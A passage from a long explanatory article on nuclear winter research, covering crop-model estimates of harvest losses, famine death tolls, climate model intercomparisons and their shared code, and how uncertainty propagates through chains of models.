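The National Academies committee found far fewer models of abrupt cooling than studies of warming. It recommended that researchers develop and compare cooling models, and it listed crops, livestock and fisheries among the major research gaps.

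### Six crop models and 5 teragrams of soot

Jägermeyr and colleagues used two sets of climate simulations, in which the land cooled by an average of 1.8°C over the first five years, rainfall fell by 8 percent and sunlight fell by 5 percent. They applied the monthly changes from these simulations to 29 years of real daily weather, then simulated maize, wheat, rice and soybeans in each year.

| Crop | Average change in production over five years |
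|---|---|
| Maize | −13% |
| Wheat | −11% |
| Rice | −3% |
| Soybeans | −17% |
| All four, in calories | −11% |

The largest single-year loss was 12.4 percent, in the fourth year. The largest fall in the UN's records since 1961 was 4.6 percent, in 2012. The paper's abstract describes the loss as four times the record, but these figures make it 2.7 times. Losses were heaviest north of 30° latitude, where low temperatures already limit crop growth. The totals exclude India and Pakistan. If those two countries grew nothing after the war, the world's loss would rise from 11 to 19 percent.

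The study tested directly for interactions. Five of the models simulated maize with only one part of the weather changed at a time. On average, cooling reduced production by 5.0 percent, less sunlight by 3.7 percent, less rain by 2.5 percent, and less heat radiated down from the sky by 0.9 percent. These losses add up to 12.1 percent, the same as the loss when everything was changed together. At 5 Tg, the separate effects therefore add up without interacting, at least in these models and on a global average.

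The individual models gave similar totals when all the changes were combined, but they agreed much less about the causes. Cooling alone cut maize production by 1.8 percent in pDSSAT and by 9.6 percent in PEPIC. Dimming cut it by 7.8 percent in GEPIC but raised it by 3 percent in LPJmL, where weaker sunlight dries out the crop less. Jägermeyr's group took the similar totals as grounds for more confidence, and PIK's press release *Regional nuclear war a risk for global food security* also presented the comparison of models as reducing uncertainty. But models that reach the same total for different reasons may not agree after a different war. They may not even agree in a different year after the same war, since sunlight is weakest in the first two years and temperature is lowest later.

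Local yields fell roughly in a straight line as cooling increased from 1.5 to 4°C. This is compatible with the sudden crop failure in the 160-day example, because farms have different amounts of warmth to spare and fail at different points. The trend can't safely be extended to a 150 Tg war. In simulations of that war, the world's cropland cools by up to 15°C, which would leave maize fields that now average 18°C well below the base temperature the crop needs to develop.

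### Maize in six wars

*Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025) simulated maize at 38,572 locations under six amounts of soot. It used Cycles, a model that tracks carbon and nitrogen through soil and plants. Annual production fell by 7 percent with 5 Tg of soot and by 80 percent with 150 Tg, and took 7 to 12 years to recover.

Shi's group simulated farmers switching to faster-ripening maize in colder weather. This raised production over the recovery period by 10 percent compared with planting the usual varieties. The estimate covers only maize and depends on farmers obtaining the right seed, which the group thought might be the main obstacle.

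Shi believed that their study was the first to estimate how much ultraviolet light would harm farming after a nuclear war. The ultraviolet light could cut annual maize production by a further 7 percent, with the worst damage six to eight years after the war. Mulhollem, in *Simulating the unthinkable*, a Penn State news release, adds this to the 80 percent and gives a worst case of 87 percent. That is probably too high for any single year, because the worst cold would come before the worst ultraviolet damage. A more important question is whether ultraviolet light would harm plants that are already cold and short of light more than healthy ones. Only an experiment with all three stresses could answer it.

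### Growth chambers, Pinatubo and 1816

Agronomists can dim a crop with shade cloth, but the cloth does little to cool the field. Blouin, Abrams and colleagues reported the first growth-chamber experiment to combine cold and dim light in *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (May 2026). They grew wheat, canola and potatoes under the conditions expected at a tropical and a temperate site in an extreme nuclear winter. The tropical chamber was kept at 18 to 20°C, with about a tenth of the light of full midday sun.

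All three crops produced viable yields in the tropical chamber, but in the temperate chamber the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. Current crop models don't include this kind of failure, so they would not have predicted it even with better values for their existing parameters. The experiment was small, and a chamber has no storms, pests or sudden frosts unless researchers add them, but it tested crops in the range of conditions that matters.

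Volcanic eruptions provide evidence from real farms. Jonathan Proctor and colleagues (2018) used national crop yields after the eruptions of El Chichón and Pinatubo to separate the effect of the altered sunlight from those of temperature and rain. The change in sunlight lowered yields of maize, soybeans, rice and wheat, so the extra scattered light did not make up for the dimming. This seems to count against LPJmL's result that dimming helps maize. Soot would probably do more harm than volcanic particles for the same loss of direct sun, because it scatters less light down to the crop. The eruptions were too weak to show how yields respond to much deeper shade, and Pinatubo's half a degree of cooling provides little evidence about crops that fail to ripen.

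The harvests of 1816, after Tambora erupted, can be used to test more of the chain, from particles in the stratosphere to what people ate. Jägermeyr's group puts the cooling at less than 1°C for about a year, yet crops failed widely and famine followed. In New England, farmers sold animals they could no longer feed, and people ate fish they had previously thought unpalatable. But there are no reliable world harvest figures for that period, crop varieties and trade were different from today's, and only one or two harvests were badly affected. The year is therefore better evidence that modest average cooling can cause famine than of how large a famine to expect.

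New England's summer frosts also show how much can depend on a few nights. Most of the crop models used by Jägermeyr's group included frost damage, but the group applied monthly changes to ordinary daily weather, which left day-to-day temperature swings unchanged. The group checked that these swings hardly changed in the 5 Tg climate simulations, but the same might not be true of a much larger war. Lili Xia and colleagues, who simulated wars of up to 150 Tg in 2022, used the climate model's own weather so that the swings could change, but their crop model did not include killing frost. Neither study could therefore show what larger swings would do to crops that frost can kill.

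### Where the figure of five billion deaths comes from

The best-known estimate of famine deaths, from Xia's group, is more than 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of threats to human survival, repeats these figures.

The group used one climate model, one crop model and one model of ocean fisheries. With 5 Tg of soot, calories from the main crops fell by an average of 7 percent over the first five years, compared with 11 percent in the six models. With 150 Tg, they fell by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. Fish catches fell less, but they supply too few calories to make much difference.

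To turn harvests into deaths, the group assumed that people eat all stored food in the first year and that international trade in food stops. Each country then feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 kilocalories a day each and gives everyone else nothing. In the case behind the headline figures, people eat half the grain that would have gone to livestock. Farmers plant the same crops in the same places and have all the irrigation water they need.

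| Soot (Tg) | Change in world food calories in year 2, livestock fed as usual | The same, if people eat half the feed grain | People without food at the end of year 2, in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −8% | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 | −24% | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 | −33% | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | −42% | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | −49% | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | −81% | −77% | 5.3 billion |

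These totals are out of a population of 6.7 billion, the number in the countries studied in 2010.

In the smaller wars, the assumptions about trade and animal feed matter more than the crop losses. With 16 Tg of soot, there would still be about 2,180 kilocalories a day for each person in the world, which is enough for everyone. The 926 million go hungry only because the study assumes that food doesn't cross borders. The same study found that ending trade without a war would leave about 5 percent of people, or 350 million, without enough domestic food. That is more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg war, because diverting feed to people in that scenario adds more food than the soot removes.

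After the largest war, sharing food helps much less. The remaining food would average roughly 530 kilocalories a day per person, enough to keep only 28 percent of people alive even if governments distributed it perfectly. That would leave 4.8 billion without food, compared with 5.3 billion when trade stops. The effect of trade depends heavily on the amount of soot, so a food study that tested trade at only one amount could easily give misleading results.

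### Export bans, seeds and emergency food

Jägermeyr's group treated trade more realistically for the 5 Tg war. In their model, a country short of maize or wheat first uses its reserves and imports, then cuts both consumption and exports. World reserves of these two grains begin at about 20 percent of a year's use, drop to 11 percent after one year and are almost gone by the fourth. By then, consumption is 13 percent lower worldwide and more than 20 percent lower in 71 countries that are home to 1.3 billion people. The modeled countries stop exporting only when their reserves run out. Real governments might stop sooner, which would spread the shortage faster.

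The loss of food imports also depends on where the crops fail. In a network model of the grain and soybean trade, most countries lost 50 to 100 percent of their food imports after 37 Tg of soot, but most lost only 25 to 50 percent after a collapse of infrastructure with a comparable effect on yields. Cold reduces yields most in the northern exporters, so a crop model's average yield loss is not enough input for a trade model.

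Farmers could respond by planting different crops. In one simulation of a 150 Tg war, moving crops to the regions that suited them best doubled food production compared with current planting patterns. But such plans also depend on trade. In *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe*, McLaughlin, Shi and colleagues looked for traditional varieties of barley, maize, rice and sorghum that would suit the new climate. The best replacements were often far away and in another country. A government that banned seed exports along with food exports could therefore make the cold more damaging to its neighbours. Shi's group proposes preparing kits of suitable seed for each region in advance, though Shi thinks internationally coordinated planning for them is unlikely.

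The end of trade would affect countries differently. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, assumed as its worst case that all the country's imports and exports would stop. A large food exporter would then keep more food at home, at least until its farms ran short of imported fuel.

Emergency foods could help too. Researchers have proposed seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from wood, and protein from microbes that feed on methane or hydrogen. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines balanced diets built on such foods for a 150 Tg war, but lists the survival of industry, energy supplies and trade among its major uncertainties. A pilot plant could show how much sugar a paper mill can make from wood, but not whether the mill would have electricity or whether its owners would sell the sugar abroad.

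### Arguments over the death toll

One objection to the figure of five billion concerns the soot. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia's estimate with the milder outcome that Reisner's group at Los Alamos expects. Xia's group cites smoke from the Canadian and Australian wildfires, which is evidence for self-lofting but not for the figure of 150 Tg. That figure assumes 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each on urban targets. This is more than twice as many warheads as in the largest of the National Academies' scenarios, which also include targets outside cities. Other wars could produce the same amount of soot, but this scenario is close to an upper limit.

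The assumption that farmers and governments barely adapt is also open to criticism. If moving crops could double production after the largest war, over a billion fewer people might die. Xia and colleagues accept that adaptation and new foods could reduce the harm, but they doubt that people could make all the changes in time to help in the second year. Their model also leaves out several things that would make matters worse, including killing frosts, ultraviolet damage and shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

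Both replies are reasonable, and the omissions work in opposite directions, so it isn't clear whether five billion is too high or too low for 150 Tg of soot. That figure estimates how many people today's farms could not feed in the second year if that much soot rose and trade stopped, which is a narrower claim than people who quote it usually suggest. The claim that 150 Tg would starve most of humanity is fairly robust, because even if production doubled and food were shared perfectly, there would be enough for only a little over half the population. The figure of 2 billion for a war between India and Pakistan is much less secure, because the same group calculated that the world could feed everyone even with 47 Tg of soot if people ate all the feed grain, wasted no food at home and shared it equally between countries.

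## What agreement between climate models shows, and the assumptions they share

Xia's group took its weather from a single climate model, so any error in that model carries through to the famine estimates. A model intercomparison can help check for such errors. Several groups run different models with the same soot input and compare the results. Because the input is identical, differences in the output must come from the models or from natural variation in the weather. Modellers can estimate this variation by running each model several times from slightly different starting conditions.

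An intercomparison can reveal structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a model contains the right processes. Repeated runs of one model can't, because they all contain the same processes. An intercomparison will still miss an error that every model shares. For nuclear winter, most of the evidence comes from separate studies that happened to use the same 5 Tg of soot.

### How long the soot lasts

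The models differ most in how long soot stays in the stratosphere. For 5 Tg of soot, the National Academies committee reports e-folding times of 2 to 3 years from E3SM, a US Department of Energy model, and about 8 years from WACCM4. After five years, 14 percent of the soot would remain if the e-folding time were 2.5 years, and 54 percent if it were 8 years. Using E3SM, Wagman and colleagues found that the soot disturbed the Earth's energy balance for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations, which could mean a few years of bad harvests rather than a decade.

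The disagreement is easy to miss in the first years. Across the studies the committee compiled, 3.5 ± 0.6 Tg of the original 5 Tg of soot remained in the second year, so comparing only peak cooling would make the models look more alike than they are.

Part of the difference may come from how high soot can rise in each model. WACCM4 simulates the atmosphere up to about 140 kilometres, whereas a Norwegian model, NorESM1-M, stops at roughly 40. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) notes that for the same 5 Tg of soot, the strongest warming was close to 50 kilometres up in WACCM4 and about 20 in the Norwegian model. A model with a low ceiling can't carry soot to the heights where it would last longest. How each model treats particles also matters, because particles that clump together fall faster.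 Running the models with identical particles would show how much of the difference is due to height.

### Adding organic smoke

In *Climate effects of a hypothetical regional nuclear war*, Pausata (2016) used the Norwegian model to simulate organic matter together with black carbon, which is usually simulated alone. According to the National Academies committee, adding 15 Tg of organic matter to 5 Tg of black carbon increased the loss of sunlight at the surface by about 20 percent in the first year, and adding 45 Tg increased it by 50 percent. When Wagman's group added 15 Tg in E3SM, the loss increased by about 75 percent.

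Both groups added the same mass, so the gap probably comes mostly from how the models represent the particles: how the organic matter mixes with the black carbon, how much light it scatters, and how fast the particles grow. In Pausata's simulations with short releases of smoke, organic matter made the particles larger, so they fell out sooner. The initial cooling was more intense than with black carbon alone, but the later effects were milder. Leaving out organic matter may therefore lead modellers to underestimate the effects in the first year and overestimate them in later years, and close agreement between simulations of pure black carbon would not reveal these errors.

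### Where the models agree

Up to about 5 Tg, each teragram of black carbon in the stratosphere reduces sunlight at the ground by about 2.7 ± 0.2 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe. The committee found this relationship consistent across models. The effect saturates at larger amounts, and the committee's fitted curve gives a loss of about 115 watts per square metre for 100 Tg, less than half as much per teragram.

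This agreement is credible partly because the equations for how light passes through the atmosphere come from basic physics, and all the models use accurate approximations to them. The laboratory value for soot's absorption also gave a crude estimate, without any climate model, of 17 watts per square metre for 5 Tg of soot, or 3.4 per teragram.

The models rely on assumptions about soot's properties to determine how strongly a gram of it absorbs light, and laboratory measurements can check those assumptions only approximately. The stated uncertainty in the slope is about 7 percent, whereas Bond and Bergstrom's laboratory value has an uncertainty of 16 percent, not counting the effect of coatings. The models therefore agree with one another more closely than the measurements justify. If soot absorbs more light than modellers assume, every simulation could be wrong in the same direction, and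 the simulations would still agree just as closely.

The agreement on temperature is weaker than it looks. The committee gives a maximum cooling of 1.4 ± 0.2°C for 5 Tg in models with a full ocean, citing three groups, led by Mills, Reisner and Toon, that all used WACCM4. The ±0.2°C is therefore mostly the spread between different set-ups of one model, and is a poor guide to how far that model might be from the truth.

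### The same code and the same soot

Stenke (2013) repeated the 5 Tg experiment because so few simulations existed. It used SOCOL, a model from a different family, which made it a better check than another run of WACCM would have been. SOCOL's climate and ozone effects were broadly similar to those in earlier work, although it lost more soot at the start.

Such checks are rare. Rutgers University's *Climate Impacts of 5 Tg Black Carbon Injections In the Published Literature* lists seven simulations published by 2019.

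| Study | Climate model | Start of release | Do particles clump together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | GISS ModelE | 15 May | No |
| Mills and colleagues, 2008 | WACCM3 | 15 May | No |
| Stenke, 2013 | SOCOL3 | 15 May | No |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | WACCM4 | 15 May | No |
| Pausata, 2016 | NorESM1-M | 1 January | Yes |
| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | WACCM4 | 15 May | No |
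| Toon and colleagues, 2019 | WACCM4 | 15 May | Yes |

Four of the seven studies used a version of WACCM. The Norwegian model uses a variant of CAM4, the atmosphere model on which WACCM4 is built. E3SM, which Wagman's group used a year later, started as a branch of the Community Earth System Model, to which WACCM4 also belongs. Six of these eight studies therefore used related code. Related models can still disagree, as E3SM and WACCM4 do on lifetimes, but an error in a part they share could affect all six.

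Many of the studies also make the same assumptions about the smoke, releasing pure black carbon between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres. Yook, Stone and colleagues' *Northern Hemisphere Wintertime Stratospheric Circulation Response to Smoke Injection* (2026) moved the war to January, added 1.7 Tg of organic carbon and ran the model 16 times, but kept WACCM4 and the same range of heights. Agreement about what soot does once it reaches those heights therefore doesn't help settle the main dispute, which is about how much soot gets there.

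The 150 Tg in the larger standard war is also an assumption. Cheung and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate by Turco's group that a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would emit between 20 and 290 Tg of black carbon. Most later studies of a full-scale war used a single value, 150 Tg, which is close to the middle of that range. Agreement between models on the cooling from 150 Tg would not be evidence that a war would emit that much black carbon.

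Some results come from only one model. The committee notes that researchers have used only the Community Earth System Model to assess how nuclear war would change the ocean's physical state and circulation. In those simulations, all but the smallest war caused an El Niño lasting several years, and after a war that produced 150 Tg of soot, the deep ocean took centuries to recover. The model represents ocean eddies, which carry a lot of heat, with approximations designed for the present-day ocean, and nobody has evaluated those approximations for a climate as different as a nuclear winter. The large famine and ozone studies also relied on versions of WACCM, so an error in how long it keeps soot aloft would affect several lines of research that might look independent.

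### Counting related models

In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman built a family tree of climate models based on how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall patterns were. Models from the same research centre tended to group together, as did some from different centres that shared code, and most new models closely resembled their predecessors. Knutti and colleagues argued that people mostly overlook these relationships, which make a collection of models harder to interpret.

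A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that n models have errors of the same typical size, and that the correlation between the errors of any two is r. Averaging the models then reduces the error only as much as averaging this number of independent models would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five models count as five independent models if the correlation between their errors, r, is 0, but as only 5/3.4, or about 1.5, if r is 0.6. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. Adding one model with independent errors would raise the effective number from about 1.5 to about 2.5, if the average gave that model enough weight.

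Shared errors also make the models' results look more certain than they are. With a correlation of 0.6, the typical spread between models is only about 63 percent of their typical error. Someone who treated the five models as independent would calculate an uncertainty for their average of about 0.28 times one model's typical error, which is about a third of the true figure of 0.82 times.

The 0.6 is only an illustration. To measure r, researchers would need observations of a nuclear winter to compare with the models' results. They could estimate it from the models' errors in simulating today's climate or the aftermath of Pinatubo, but errors that are unrelated under a thin volcanic cloud might be closely related under thick soot. The correlation also depends on which assumption is being tested. It is probably high for an assumption such as injection height, and lower for the particles' rate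 of fall, which modellers handle in different ways.

### Is agreement evidence?

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker doubted that agreement between climate models has any special significance as evidence. Agreement should increase our confidence in a prediction if the models are less likely to agree on it when it is false than when it is true. But existing collections contain whatever models research centres happened to build, not a set designed to cover the full range of plausible ones. These models often share the same simplifications, so they could easily agree on a false prediction.

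Another philosopher, Elisabeth Lloyd, argued in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (2010) that what models have in common can be a reason to trust their agreement as well as to doubt it. Models of global warming all include the physics of greenhouse gases but differ in how they treat clouds, oceans and much else. If they all simulate warming, the result probably comes from the shared physics and not from a quirk of any one model. Scientists also have separate evidence for that physics and for many of the models' other assumptions.

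Lloyd's argument works well for dimming. The models share the physics of light absorption, which experimenters have measured in laboratories, and they give similar results even though their winds and clouds differ. The argument also supports the claim that soot in the stratosphere would cool the ground, since the eruption of Pinatubo tested the link between dimming and cooling. But much of the support comes from the laboratory measurements and the eruption, and agreement between the models adds less than it might seem to.

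Parker's doubts are much more serious for the size and length of the cooling. The models disagree about how long soot lasts, and the narrow range for peak cooling comes from one model. There is no agreement between models to evaluate for the ocean's response. The six crop models also show the risk of relying on a matching final number, because they gave similar total losses for different reasons.

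### A Canadian model with a warm summer

Cheung's group was the first to simulate a nuclear war with CanESM5, a Canadian model built independently of the models used before. The group released 12, 16, 20 or 24 Tg of black carbon over the United States and Russia during the first week of January, at the usual heights, and followed the climate for 20 years. It ran the 20 Tg case 15 times and each of the others three times.

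At first the surface cooled, as expected. With 20 Tg, some northern continental areas were about 8°C colder in January and February. But by the first summer, some land areas were warmer than they would have been without a war, by 3 to 5°C around Tibet, 2 to 3°C in western North America and 1 to 2°C in northern Africa. The cold then returned and lasted for years.

| Change compared with no war | 12 Tg | 24 Tg |
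|---|---|---|
| Global temperature, first January and February | −0.39°C | −0.60°C |
| Global temperature, first June to August | +0.36°C | −0.10°C |
| Global temperature, years 6 to 15 | −0.17°C | −0.62°C |
| Most soot above about 15 km | 2.0 Tg | 5.2 Tg |

In CanESM5, doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg multiplied the amount above 15 kilometres by 2.6 and the cooling in years 6 to 15 by 3.6. Mass and lifetime interacted because thicker smoke lofts itself more strongly, as in the invented example of the experimenter who tested only small amounts of smoke. Doubling the long-term cooling simulated for 12 Tg would give 0.34°C, a little over half of what the model simulates for 24 Tg.

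The Canadian model roughly agreed with the others on dimming. Each teragram of soot in the air blocked 2.9 to 3.6 watts of sunlight per square metre in the first summer and 2.0 to 2.4 in later years. The figure from earlier studies, 2.7, falls between these ranges. This agreement is stronger evidence than another result from WACCM would be.

Cheung and colleagues attribute the warm summer mainly to heat radiated downwards. Over two thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. While it remained, it heated the air, which sent more infrared radiation to the ground. The hot layer also made the lower atmosphere more stable, so the ground lost less heat through evaporation and rising air. With 12 Tg of soot, the extra infrared was 6.4 watts per square metre in the first summer. With 24 Tg, the extra infrared was about the same but the loss of sunlight doubled,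 which would explain why the global warming disappeared.

In their public reviews of *Unexpected land-surface warming*, both referees asked for major changes. One of them, Alan Robock, suspected that soot lingering in the upper troposphere had evaporated clouds and let in more sun. He also pointed to summer warming over Africa and Asia in simulations of a volcanic eruption, where a weaker monsoon had produced fewer clouds. The other referee, who was anonymous, observed that the loss of sunlight was at least twice the gain in infrared, so infrared alone could not explain the warming. This referee suspected a change in the winds, and thought three runs were enough to estimate the amount of soot but not the temperature.

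Cheung's group has since examined the clouds and found that cover increased in northern Africa where the land warmed, which counts against Robock's explanation there. Cover decreased in parts of Tibet and western North America. The air over all three regions held more water vapour, which also sends heat down to the ground. This makes the infrared explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that a real atmosphere would hold so much soot at those heights for so long. Other models lost less than a third of their soot in the first year. CanESM5 has a coarse stratosphere with a ceiling below 50 kilometres, and it became unstable with more than about 40 Tg of soot, so the group couldn't use it to repeat the 150 Tg war scenario. The journal's page still showed no final version of the paper in October 2026.

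The best test of the warming would be to repeat the experiment in a model with a higher ceiling and more realistic particles. If the warming recurred with a similar amount of soot in the upper troposphere, it would probably be real. If the soot rose quickly into the stratosphere and the land stayed cold, the warming would look like a result of weak lofting in CanESM5. Zhuo and colleagues, who include Cheung and Kushner, have already simulated 16 Tg from a US–Russian war in WACCM6, with the smoke released at the same heights over seven days. If that simulation also began in January, comparing the first summers would be an easy first step. Cheung's group could also hold the clouds fixed in CanESM5, or place the same soot higher, and see whether the warming disappeared.

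Even if the warming is real, it would do little for food supplies, because it was brief, rainfall stayed below normal, and the warmest areas were mostly dry places with few crops. The stronger-than-proportional lofting matters more, and three runs are better evidence for it.

### The comparison that the National Academies proposed

Robock also objected that Cheung's group had called for model comparisons but had not used the same amounts of soot as earlier studies. The group was interested in the low end of estimates for a US–Russian war, whereas the earlier studies had simulated wars between India and Pakistan. Both choices are reasonable, but when studies simulate different wars, readers can't easily tell which differences in the results come from the models.

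The National Academies committee proposed a series of comparisons that would avoid this. Fire and plume modellers would supply lower and upper bounds, and climate modellers would then run several models with the same set of smoke amounts, compositions, heights, seasons and locations. The climate modellers would in turn give bounds to crop and economic modellers.

Running several models of each stage on the same inputs would isolate the disagreements within that stage. If all the climate models were given the same soot at the same height and its lifetime still ranged from 2 to 8 years, the spread would come from the climate models rather than the fire models. This would also end the reliance on one model for the ocean.

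Separate bounds on two inputs can hide how they depend on each other. Suppose a war against cities with little fuel produces 2 Tg of soot, 10 percent of which reaches the stratosphere, and a war against dense cities produces 10 Tg, 80 percent of which does. The stratosphere receives 0.2 Tg in the first war and 8 Tg in the second. A climate modeller who received only the bounds of 2 to 10 Tg and 10 to 80 percent would also have to consider 10 Tg with 10 percent and 2 Tg with 80 percent, though neither combination occurs in this example. Fire modellers could avoid this problem by passing on the mass, composition and height of the smoke from each simulated fire as a set.

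Matched sets would not help with effects that a later step has on an earlier one. In Yook's scenario, for example, the smoke enters the atmosphere over four days. Smoke from the first day's fires would warm the air above and might stop later plumes from rising as far, but the plume simulations would be finished before the climate simulations calculated that warming. Testing for this effect would require some simulations that run fires and climate together. Wagman's group linked the two only from fires to climate.

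The proposal doesn't seem to have got far. The committee did not say which comparison should come first. *Multi-Agency Cooperation Needed to Accurately Model Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Daniel 2025) quotes Antonio Busalacchi, president of the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, as saying that the problem needs "a whole-of-government approach". According to the Stanford notice for Toon's lecture, no US federal agency has a research programme on nuclear winter. If that is right, the government has probably not started on the comparisons. The Future of Life Institute, a private non-profit, funded the Canadian simulations.

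## How uncertainty passes through a chain of models

Until someone runs those comparisons, researchers have to estimate how wrong a final answer might be by combining the uncertainties of the separate links. The result depends on how uncertain each link is, whether the errors in different links are related, and how much an error in each link's input changes its output.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

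George Carrier (1986), in *Nuclear Winter*, combined the uncertainties by simple multiplication. For each factor that determines the amount of smoke, he divided the highest plausible value by the lowest. Data on large fires suggested that 2 to 6 percent of burned fuel turns into smoke, a ratio of 3. He thought the ratio was at least 2 for the amount of fuel, at least 2 for the fraction that burns, and at least 3 for the fraction of smoke particles that stay small enough to block sunlight well. Multiplying the four ratios gives 36, close to the ratio of about 33 between the ends of the National Research Council's range, 20 to 650 Tg.

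The smoke reaches those extremes only if all four factors are at the same end of their ranges. If the factors are independent, a high value of one will often offset a low value of another. If each of Carrier's ranges also has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, the combined 90 percent range is only about sixfold from bottom to top, not 36-fold.

This calculation uses logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. Modellers often give each factor a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and describe its width by the geometric standard deviation. If that is 2, there is about a 68 percent chance that the true value lies between half and twice the central estimate. For independent factors, the squared logarithms add up. Four invented factors with geometric standard deviations of 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 2 give

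(ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)² ≈ 1.29

The standard deviation of the product's logarithm is the square root of 1.29, or about 1.14. Because 90 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, the product's 90 percent range extends by a factor of e^(1.645 × 1.14), or about 6.5, above and below its median.

Multiplying the central estimates gives the central estimate of the amount of smoke, but not the average, or expected, amount. In this example the average is about 1.9 times higher, because an amount six times the central estimate raises the average far more than an amount one-sixth of it lowers the average.

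### When errors go together

The factors in a nuclear winter are probably not independent. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the processes as "dynamically intertwined". For example, a city with more fuel produces more soot and a hotter fire, which lifts a larger share of the soot.

If two factors have a correlation of r, the sum gains a term of 2r times the product of their logarithms. In the invented example, the 90 percent range is 6.5 times either way without correlation, but about 8.9 if the two widest factors have a correlation of 0.5 and about 4.4 if they have a correlation of −0.5. If all four factors were perfectly correlated, the range would be 37 times either way.

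Negative correlations are plausible too. In a reply to the online essay *Nuclear winter scepticism*, someone who had built a probabilistic model of nuclear winter pointed out that a war with a third fewer weapons would produce more than two thirds of the soot, because the remaining weapons would hit targets with more fuel on average. The number of weapons and the fuel per target therefore partly offset each other, so a model that draws them independently will exaggerate the range of soot estimates.

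The people who choose the input values can also make them correlated. *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that making each of four inputs 50 percent more favourable to cooling multiplies the soot by five. A team that leans slightly towards alarm or reassurance at every step could easily shift the result this much without any single choice looking unreasonable.

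*Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990) gives a range of 20 to 290 Tg of black carbon for a full-scale war, which is narrower than the invented range. According to Cheung's group, it allows for uncertainty in how much material would burn and how much soot it would emit. The geometric mean of the two ends is about 76 Tg, and each end differs from it by a factor of 3.8. A factor of 6.5 around the same centre would give a range of 12 to 490 Tg. The usual figure of 150 Tg is about twice the geometric mean, which is a more natural centre for a product than the ordinary midpoint.

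Turco's range may well understate the total uncertainty. It covers only emissions from fires in one kind of war, so it leaves out uncertainty about how many weapons the two sides would use and how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Four years earlier, *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for `nuclear winter' studies* (1986) found that published values for the separate factors allowed anything from minor to massive effects on climate.

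### Does uncertainty always grow along the chain?

Each link in the chain from war to society adds unknowns of its own, but it can also reduce the uncertainty passed on from earlier links. The total uncertainty therefore doesn't have to grow at every link, although the National Academies committee wrote that "the overall uncertainty for the outcome increases monotonically" along the chain.

Let s be the standard deviation of the logarithm of a quantity, and let e be the percentage by which a link's output changes when its input changes by 1 percent. For small errors,

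s² of the output ≈ e² × s² of the input + s² added by the link

If e is well below 1 and the link adds little uncertainty, the output is less uncertain than the input. For example, e was only about 0.2 for the effect of the climate's long-term sensitivity on peak cooling after Pinatubo.

Dimming by thick smoke also has a low e. The committee noted that dimming might stop growing in proportion to the amount of smoke once the smoke is thick enough. Applying the optical depth calculation for evenly spread soot to Turco's range gives these figures for an overhead sun.

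| Quantity | 20 Tg | 290 Tg | Higher value ÷ lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot | 20 Tg | 290 Tg | 14.5 |
| Share of sunlight absorbed | 25% | 99% | 3.9 |
| Share of sunlight transmitted | 75% | 1.4% | 53 |

The uncertainty shrinks if the next link depends on how much light the smoke absorbs, but grows if it depends on how much light gets through.

A frost threshold can magnify uncertainty or remove it, depending on how close the forecast temperature is to the threshold. Suppose a few hours at −2°C kill a maize crop, and a model predicts a low of between −1 and −3°C on the coldest night of the season. The forecast is good to within a degree, but the farmer could have a full harvest or none. If the model instead predicted a low of between −5 and −15°C, the crop would certainly die, even though the temperature would be much less certain.

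In simulations by Cheung and colleagues, self-lofting magnifies uncertainty about the amount of soot. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg roughly doubled the loss of sunlight in the first summer but nearly quadrupled it in years 6 to 15, from 0.8 to 3.0 watts per square metre. A factor-of-two uncertainty in the soot would therefore become an uncertainty of nearly a factor of four in the later dimming.

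So the committee's statement is wrong as a general rule, though one version of it holds. If smoke is the only route from the war to the harvest, a researcher who knows exactly which war took place can't learn more from that about the harvest than about the smoke. Later links can lose information about the war but can't add to it, so the connection between cause and outcome weakens along the chain, even where the range of outcomes narrows.

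### Finding out which inputs matter

A modeller with a dozen uncertain inputs can't study them all equally well, so it helps to know which ones cause most of the uncertainty in the output. Many researchers look for these by changing one input at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed this practice across about 19 scientific fields. Of the 43 earth science papers in its sample, 13 changed one input at a time and 11 varied inputs together. The review could classify only 5 of the 43 as using linear models, for which changing one input at a time is enough.

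Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and divides up the variance of the output, a measure of its spread. The shares are known as Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains the two main ones:

- The first-order index is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if one learned the true value of that input alone.
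- The total index adds every interaction that involves the input. It equals the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if one knew all the other inputs.

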